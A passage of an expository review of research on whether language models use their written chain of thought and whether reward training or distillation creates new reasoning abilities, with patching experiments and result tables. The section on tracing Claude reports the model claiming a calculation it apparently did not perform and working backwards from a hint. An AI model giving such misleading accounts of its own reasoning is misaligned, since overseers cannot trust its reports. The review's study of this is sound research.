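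| | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fact that differs | The guide of Zorp is Melk | The guide of Zorp is Vand |
| Facts in both | The rival of Melk is Tusk; the rival of Vand is Plim | The same |
| Step 1 | Melk | Vand |
| Step 2 | Tusk | Plim |
| Answer | Tusk | Plim |

The researchers run the altered prompt and save the activations at "Vand" in step 1. Then they run the original prompt until the model has written "Melk", replace the activations there at one layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue. The prompt still gives Melk as Zorp's guide, and the visible step still reads "Melk".

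If the model now answers Plim, its answer depended on the content of step 1. If it still answers Tusk, it reached the answer some other way, perhaps by going back to the facts. Any other answer means the patch disrupted the computation without steering it toward Plim. The accuracy figure for false entries in Zhang and colleagues' experiment couldn't distinguish between these cases. For comparison with the patch, the researchers also edited the text, replacing the word "Melk" with "Vand" and letting the model continue.

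In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, patching at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, and text editing did so in 88.2%. Several controls make it unlikely that the patch worked merely by disturbing the model:

- Patching the same activations into a random position outside the steps produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time.
- When the patch came from an unrelated problem, the model gave the unrelated name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases.
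- Patching after the model had already answered never changed anything.
- Patching the fact in the prompt, then letting the model write all its steps again, produced the predicted answer 83% of the time.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat 83 as the maximum that patching could achieve. They report that the patched steps reached about 96% of this maximum, although 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%.

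The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Patching at its best middle layer succeeded in 54.8% of cases overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six. Text editing succeeded in 67.6% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps stop affecting its answers as problems get harder. But only 120 of its 250 original runs were correct and in the required format, compared with 224 for the larger model, so the figures for long chains probably come from few problems.

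### Does text editing overstate the effect?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that text editing exaggerates how much the steps matter, especially on easy problems. In Qwen3-4B, text edits worked more often than activation patching, by 20.2 percentage points on two-hop problems and 6.6 on six-hop problems. The gap narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer problems, while the patching rate stayed between 75 and 79%.

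Their figures are also consistent with the opposite reading, that patching understates the effect. A text edit changes the word for every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 can't undo any information that later positions took from "Melk" in earlier layers. Text editing also did better than patching the fact itself, so the patching method seems to miss some real dependence. If changing a written word changes the answer, the word had a causal effect, by whatever route. Treating text-editing scores as upper bounds, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend, is reasonable under either reading.

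At very early layers, a patch is almost the same as swapping the word, which is why the analysis emphasises layer 8. If two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of one. The test is also limited to two small models from one family and an artificial task whose instructions require the model to write every step.

### Why the same model scored zero elsewhere

Seven months earlier, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, had found no sign that Qwen3-4B used written reasoning on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They compared a prompt that included reasoning with one that didn't, and copied activations from the second into the positions of the reasoning in the first. Δ<sub>cot</sub> is the resulting fall in the log probability of the correct answer. Δ<sub>ctrl</sub> is the average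 fall when they did the same at equally many random positions elsewhere. Apart from a floor that keeps the denominator from getting too small, their index for each layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

and they set it to zero when both falls are negligible. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. If both lower it by 0.6, the index is zero. A zero can therefore mean that losing the reasoning did serious damage, but no more than losing other parts of the prompt.

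Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on average across its layers. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Sathyanarayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lookups among made-up names | Questions about the real world |
| Reasoning text | Written by the model | Taken from the dataset |
| Source of the patch | A run with a different step | A prompt without reasoning |
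| Measure | Answers that change to a predicted one | Lost probability beyond a control |
| Layers | Headline figure from layer 8 | Average over all 36 |
| Sample | 851 patched steps | 20 questions |

The task alone could account for much of the difference. No model can have learned about Zorp's guide in training, but Qwen3-4B may well have learned that Aristotle had no laptop. This would also explain why the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, at 0.0555, but lower on the lookups. A more capable model needs less help with questions it can already answer, as Lanham and colleagues found, but may be better at following a chain of unfamiliar names. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' index also varied by problem, ranging from 0 to 0.87 across 20 arithmetic problems for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model.

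The measure raises more serious doubts. The StrategyQA prompts supplied facts and evidence from the dataset, so the experiment tested how the model used text it had not written. The prompt, as printed in the paper, also ends with the correct answer. If the scoring applies to an answer placed after that, the model only has to copy it. The prompt without reasoning is also much shorter, so most positions in the reasoning have no counterpart to copy activations from, and it is unclear what replaced the activations at those positions.

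Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that their index misses information the model reads at earlier layers and moves to other positions. Patching the reasoning after that point doesn't change the answer, even though the reasoning affected it. This happened in the lookups, where patching a step in Qwen3-4B had no effect by layer 20. But it can't fully explain the zero scores, because the index was also zero in the first layers, before the model could have read much of the reasoning.

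I therefore think the zero is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B ignores its reasoning, even on StrategyQA. The 76.9% is better evidence, but only for tasks where the model has to find each link in the prompt.

### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also go from a run with reasoning into a run without it. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, recorded attention-head outputs while Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote out solutions to 32 arithmetic problems. They inserted these outputs, at the position just before the answer, into a run where the model answered directly. No single head made a meaningful difference, but patching a set of heads moved the model's output towards the one it gave after reasoning. Head outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so some of the information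 in them isn't specific to one problem.

Switching off one such set of heads reduced accuracy with chain of thought from 66% to zero, while switching off random heads reduced it to 38%. But switching off a set chosen by its response to random activations reduced it to 12.5%, so part of the damage may come from disabling heads that the model is generally sensitive to. Without the selected heads, the model also failed to state a final answer or confused the question with the worked example. The heads are needed to produce a coherent solution, but this doesn't show that they do the reasoning.

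The effect may depend on scale. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable components called features. Moving a few features from chain-of-thought runs into direct-answer runs made the answer significantly more probable in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but had no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter one.

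### Reasoning steps without words

A written step affects the rest of the computation through the activations it produces, so perhaps a model could reason without writing words. Two training methods, Coconut and CODI, try this by feeding activation vectors back into the network as the next inputs, without choosing a token. Coconut uses the final hidden state itself. CODI also trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps.

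Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one of six latent steps with zeros. This changed 10–20% of answers or more on school maths problems in several models, and mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. They also measured how changing one step affected the model's predictions at each later step. In written reasoning, a step mainly influenced the next one, while latent steps often directly influenced steps beyond the next one. In Coconut, early steps tended to act on the last. As with attention heads, the remaining steps may make up for a missing one, so the small number of changed answers doesn't show that latent steps are useless.

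In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained CODI on a task from the same family as Cabannes and colleagues'. Each update multiplies the state by the next input, adds 1, and takes the remainder after division by 50. With two updates, CODI formed the intermediate state. When they gave it a wrong second input, patching in the correct activations at the first latent step restored about 80% of the answers. With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate states could be reliably decoded.

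The network can skip the early steps, probably because some multiplications map different states to the same result. In this system, multiplying by 10 sends both 3 and 48 to 30, because 480 leaves a remainder of 30. It then no longer matters which of the two the state was, so a network can discard much of the history and still do well. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps every state distinct, so the network needs the full history. In tests with prime divisors, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation weakened or vanished.

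On similar tasks, training that required the model to write out every state produced a step-by-step circuit, while CODI training produced a partial shortcut. The networks and task details also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the orderly structure of written reasoning may come partly from what the training target requires. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues from causal evidence that, in a chess model, the weights matter more than latent steps used as a scratchpad.

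### Tracing arithmetic inside Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and how they influence each other. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own method of adding.

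Claude's written reasoning matched its traced computation in some cases but not in others. When it calculated the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active at the intermediate step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. For example, if the hint is 4 and the last step multiplies by 5, the previous step must give 0.8, and a model can write 0.8 without calculating the cosine.

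Claude could also reason without writing out the steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. As in the lookup test, changing one intermediate step changed the answer as predicted, but here the step existed only in the activations.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes failures of such silent reasoning in which a model worked out the first step too late for the remaining layers to use the result. Sending that result back to an earlier layer could correct the error, much as writing it down would.

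Anthropic's tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the tools may have introduced artefacts. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than changing a feature and seeing the predicted answer appear.

### Written reasoning as a projection

In the lookups, the chain-of-thought text is both an output of the model's internal computation and an input to it. The model produces "Melk", then reads it back and uses it to find the next name. The projection view, on which a chain of thought would be the outward effect of an internal computation, leaves out this second step.

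The lookup patch is also compatible with the view Wang defends, that reasoning takes place mainly in hidden states, because the answer followed the patched activations even though the visible word was different. But in an ordinary run those activations come from reading the word, so the view that the written steps do the reasoning predicts the same result. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no general answer to where the reasoning takes place, since their network relied on its last written entry until training on false entries taught it to recover the true one from its activations.

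A written step can also affect a model's final answer without describing how the model computed that step. Suppose a model writes that 36 + 59 = 95 because 6 + 9 = 15 and it carries the 1, then doubles 95 to get 190. If replacing 95 with 96 changes the result to 192, this shows that the model used the number it wrote, but not that it got that number by carrying a 1.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it reviewed explicitly treat the text as a way to interpret the model. It recommends checking the text against causal tests, such as activation patching, before relying on it. Which test to use depends on the claim. A researcher can check whether the model used 95 by changing the number and seeing what follows, but checking whether it carried the 1 requires looking at the computation that came before the text.

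## Reasoning models compared with their base models

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in post-training to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The main method is reinforcement learning with an automatic check on the final answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

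Reward training changes the objective but not the architecture, so comparing a reasoning model with its base model shows what a new objective adds to existing weights. The method is limited because when every solution sampled for a problem fails, they all get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Some researchers conclude that reward training only selects among solutions the base model already writes occasionally, while others report that it creates abilities the base model lacked.

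### Counting rare successes

Ordinary accuracy counts one attempt per problem, so it can't distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that rarely does. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, can. If each sample succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, but a pass@128 of about 92%.

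Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reward on school and competition maths. With one attempt per problem, the reasoning models were well ahead. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its reasoning version.

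A model given many attempts may guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school maths set GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. The reasoning model also solved 25, and 23 of those had at least one valid chain of thought. The curves crossed on programming tasks too, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because code has to pass a series of tests.

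It may seem odd that training can raise accuracy and still leave a model able to solve fewer problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that reward training can push success rates towards the extremes. Suppose a test has only two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
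| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Training maximises the average reward, which can rise even if the model gets worse at a particular problem.

The two models' average scores can cross even if the base model can't solve every problem the reasoning model solves. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, checked individual problems for a small Qwen maths model. They picked the 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token but got right after reward training. The base model solved 23.5% of these on average with one sample per problem, and all 29 with 64 samples per problem.

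This is good evidence for selection in these models, which are all fairly small and were trained on familiar kinds of problems. However, Yue and colleagues' result concerns the reward training of early 2025, and they suggest that training at larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction, might do more.

### Better sampling without training

If reward training mostly makes good solutions more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without changing any weights or checking any answers. They sampled whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of the probability that the base model gives them:

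$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)^{4}.$$

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. An ordinary sampler chooses B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature by a factor of 4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so the sampler chooses B 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the sampler chooses A 61% of the time. Sampling from powers of whole-solution probabilities therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable solution over one that leads to several less probable ones.

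Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate this. The model writes a block of text, and the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps the old or the new version with odds that depend on their probabilities, and repeats the process before moving on to the next block. Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
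|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model with power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reward training on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the base model's sampling temperature alone closes about two-thirds of its gap with the reward-trained model on maths, so a large part of that model's apparent improvement comes from less random sampling. Power sampling closes most of the rest, though it generates almost nine times as many tokens. It also keeps the solutions varied, and with many attempts it did as well as the base model, while the reward-trained model did worse.

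The base model's weights stayed the same, so these gains can't come from anything it lacked. However, the comparison is a weak test when reward training works poorly. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, reward training barely changed the maths score and lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so outperforming the reward-trained version is weak evidence in that case.

### Combining steps the model can already do

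With ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows what the base model saw during pretraining. Controlled studies avoid this by teaching a model everything it needs from scratch, or by inventing operations that no training text contains. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions *f* and *g*, but never on *f*(*g*(*x*)). According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reward training then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

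Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can look as if it created a new ability to solve whole problems. Wang, Li and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A set of 128 samples would then contain no correct solution about 73% of the time, so the problem would often look impossible for the model. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time, and 128 samples will almost certainly include a success.

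To test this, they rewarded models only for single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on these problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability. One could equally call it selection, since the model could already do every step. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to define a capability by single steps or by whole problems.

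The same calculation shows why pass@k can't prove that an ability is absent. After 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.3%.

### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when reward training extends a model's range. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then gave copies of it reward training on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

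- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it used.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could still solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed.
- Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably have this effect.

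The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues call the range where reward training produces gains the model's "edge of competence", and use it to explain the conflicting results. Reward training can add little except reliability on standard maths benchmarks, because they resemble much of the base models' pretraining data, but it can add more on artificial tasks.

Pretraining data also determined whether a skill carried over to problems in a different setting, such as animals in a zoo instead of teachers in a school. Reward training on both settings produced success on problems with up to 20 operations in the new setting if at least 1% of the pretraining text consisted of simple two-operation problems in that setting, but it failed if the share was 0.1% or zero. The architecture and the reward were the same throughout, so the difference came from the pretraining data.

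### Separate skills and complete solutions

Qu tested whether having the separate skills is enough. The tasks used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applied in that order to 52814, they give 28145 and then 58145. Each test problem took two to four steps and used both operations.

Qu trained three small models on different mixtures of examples, then gave them all the same reward training. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved at least once in 64 samples, before and after the reward training:

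| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations and 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Both operations and 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| One operation and 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |

In the first row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but only Gemma learned to combine them. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reward training, although it solved none of the test problems. Rewarding a few successes may have been enough for it to start learning. Qu proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

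In the second row, reward training raised the share of problems Qwen3 solved within 64 samples from 18% to 48%. Training therefore did more than make existing successes reliable, since the model now solved many problems that its base version had not solved in 64 samples. The base version may have had a small chance on these, but what it learned from the problems it could solve evidently helped with others.

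Testing skills separately can be misleading. The models in the last row almost never performed the second operation correctly when asked for it alone, but they used it within complete solutions and improved with reward training. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing skills separately predicts anything beyond what testing complete solutions does.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the separate skills. Its questions about fictional people required a model to combine a fact learned in training with one given in the prompt. One version of the model first practised the two skills separately, and another practised the combined task. After reward training, the first version stayed well ahead of its starting point even with 512 samples per question. The second version's lead over its starting point disappeared at about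 32 samples, as expected from selection. But the first version already answered 24–35% of the combined questions correctly before reward training, depending on how new the questions were, so it had plenty of complete solutions to reinforce. The result therefore also fits Qu's account.

In other studies, too, results depended on whether training included tasks that combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training on chains of three to five subproblems helped only if the earlier supervised examples included two-part chains, a result it describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models rewarded on two maths skills separately often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but usually failed when a problem required both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under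 Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills could be insufficient for combined tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that single-step training did improve performance on longer problems. This may be because their algebraic expressions determine which operation comes next, whereas in a maths problem the model usually has to work out how to combine two methods.

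Success also depends on how skills are combined. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward-trained models succeeded with more numbers than they had trained on and with expressions of unfamiliar shape. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, such as *a* + (*b* × (*c* − *d*)), a pattern that a single pass@k figure would not show.

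### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's cues

Sampling shows which solutions a base model can write, but not which parts of the network produce them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance in its base model. They separated reasoning steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from the timing of those steps.

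1. **Categories.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a small sparse autoencoder on these averages. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, which another language model then named.
2. **Steering vectors.** They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models made different predictions. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the reasoning model's choice of token more probable.
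3. **Cues.** During a new problem, both models predict every token. If they agree, the program writes that token. If they disagree, it reads the current category from the reasoning model's activations, adds the matching vector to the base model, and lets the base model choose the token.

The result is a hybrid, which the team scored by the share of the accuracy gap it closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

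On GSM8K, for instance, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the reward-trained model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. The team also tested distilled models, which had supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Reasoning model | Post-training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
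| ORZ-0.5B | Reward | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reward | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | Reward | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | Reward | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
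| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The average is about 76% for the reward-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which matches the average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. In the hybrids for reward-trained models, the program steered only 5–12% of tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones.

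### How much the hybrid proves

The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, so some of its success might come from that model's help. Even a disagreement between the two models is useful, because it marks a place where the base model may be about to go wrong. The controls show that knowing where to steer is not enough. On two reward-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. When the program steered at the right places but chose the category at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. With random vectors in place of the learned ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

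Venhoff and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that a few vectors applied to so few tokens can't contain enough information to reveal the answers. In a 500-token solution with 6% of tokens steered, the reasoning model would send about 30 signals, each a choice among up to 15 categories. Together these could carry more than 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the categories encode answers, but the small number of signals doesn't rule it out.

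A more serious limitation is that the cues come from the reasoning model, which may have to detect a mistake in a line before it can signal the base model to check that line. Detecting the mistake could account for most of the difficulty. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out many useful steps when it is cued externally, but not how the reasoning model determines when to give the cues or whether the base model contains anything that could. A better test would take the cues from the base model's own activations. If that closed most of the performance gap between the two models, the case for pure selection would be much stronger.

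The results also differ between small and large models, which the averages don't show. On competition maths, only 49–60% of the improvement was recovered for the two larger reward-trained models, so about half remains unexplained.

The contrast with distillation is clearest at 32 billion parameters, because all three reasoning models of that size started from the same base model and reached similar accuracy. On MATH500, the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap for the reward-trained model and about 15% for each of the other two. Different post-training must therefore have changed the base model in different ways. It is less certain that distillation installed new reasoning steps, since Venhoff and colleagues concede that their vectors may just capture its changes poorly.

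### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often stop partway, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where this backtracking comes from in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is one of the distilled models for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered essentially nothing.

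The researchers ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on solutions that the distilled model had written. They averaged the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted its average activations over the solutions as a whole. Adding the resulting vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had about the same effect, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

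So the base model already contained a direction that backtracking can use, and fine-tuning gave that direction a new effect on the output. The change was therefore neither purely creation nor purely selection. This may also explain why steering the base model failed for this pair in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, since a vector can't trigger a behaviour if the later layers have not learned to respond to it.

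The direction probably represents something more abstract than the word "Wait", because it doesn't simply raise that word's probability. It is active in many places where the distilled model doesn't backtrack, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues therefore regard it as one part of the mechanism. They studied a single distilled model, so the result doesn't show that reward training reuses representations in the same way.

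### What changes during reward training

To follow a network's features through training, Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from all the checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. If they had trained a new autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 100 in one would not correspond to feature 100 in the next.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Across 13 checkpoints, most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in late layers than in early ones. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas, while those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

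Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model:

| | Starting model | With steering | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Any answer in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Their abstract reports that steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain. Most of this gain came from better formatting. When the team counted correct answers regardless of format, steering and short reward training each made only a modest difference. Scores on a reasoning benchmark that requires a particular format can therefore rise sharply when the model has mainly learned to format its answers correctly.

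Longer training had a larger effect, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features whose removal badly damaged the model's arithmetic, but adding those features to the base model recovered little of the gain. They applied their vectors constantly, whereas Venhoff and colleagues, who recovered much more, applied theirs at chosen moments. This difference in timing may partly explain the difference in results, though the models and features also differed.

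Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for new concepts using Tic-Tac-Toe, a game simple enough to list every position. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on the game with rewards. The trained models chose the best move 27–76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up. The starting models did so 0.4–8.0% of the time, even when forced to use the right answer format, so formatting wasn't the main cause of the improvement here.

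The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about the game from the activations of the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before reward training, the probes already identified perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less accurate at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block, and at recognising boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. Training left both scores almost unchanged, at about 0.86 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did change how prominent some facts were in the activations. In a middle layer, boards from different stages of the game became much more clearly separated.

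To find which layers determine the model's move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. Copying at layer 25 of 28 changed the answer to the source board's best move in 66 cases. Activations from an unrelated board had this effect in only 12 cases, and copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change the model's behaviour.

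Nagar and Tan conclude that reward training adds no information about concepts and only reorganises what the model already represents. The evidence for this is good for the concepts they tested. But a model that represents the board and rarely picks the best move differs from one that usually picks it, so training must have taught the model to turn the board into a move. The probes also use activations only from the end of the prompt, so they would miss any strategic reasoning that the model develops as it writes. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limit, which matters for models that learn to reason in written steps.

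### Where sampling and internal evidence meet

Both kinds of evidence favour selection when reward training is short and the problems are familiar. Base models already write the correct solutions occasionally, and the internal changes are small, occur late in the network and are partly related to format. Du and colleagues found both patterns in one project, but used different Qwen models for the two tests.

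Sampling and steering experiments also give consistent results on distillation. Yue and colleagues report that distilled models, unlike reward-trained ones, can solve problems beyond their base model's range. Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors recovered much less of what models learned from distillation than of what they learned from reward training. The same flaw is unlikely to explain both results, since sampling counts correct answers and steering intervenes on activations.

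The strongest evidence for creation so far is behavioural. Zhang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Qu showed that reward training can extend what a model solves, but they did not identify the circuits responsible. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work the question of which attention heads combine the two skills. The internal studies mostly examined models whose gains selection could largely explain. The Tic-Tac-Toe players are an exception, but nobody tested their base models with many samples.

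Qu's models would be good for combining these methods because their operations are known and their training history is controlled. One could build Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid from Qwen3-1.7B before and after its reward training, and test it on problems that the earlier version failed 64 times in a row. If steering the earlier version at the right moments solved these problems, reward training had probably taught the model when to use each operation. If steering failed but transplanting a few heads from the trained version worked, that would be evidence that training had built a new connection between the operations.

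## Instruction-tuned models compared with their base models

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe, while a tuned model gives the tiramisu recipe. Researchers disagree about whether this training builds a capability or brings out one the base model already has, as they do about reward training for reasoning.

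### The claim that tuning is superficial

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges rated the model's responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They inferred a small change in the model from a small amount of training, as OpenAI did from the small amount of compute used to train InstructGPT.

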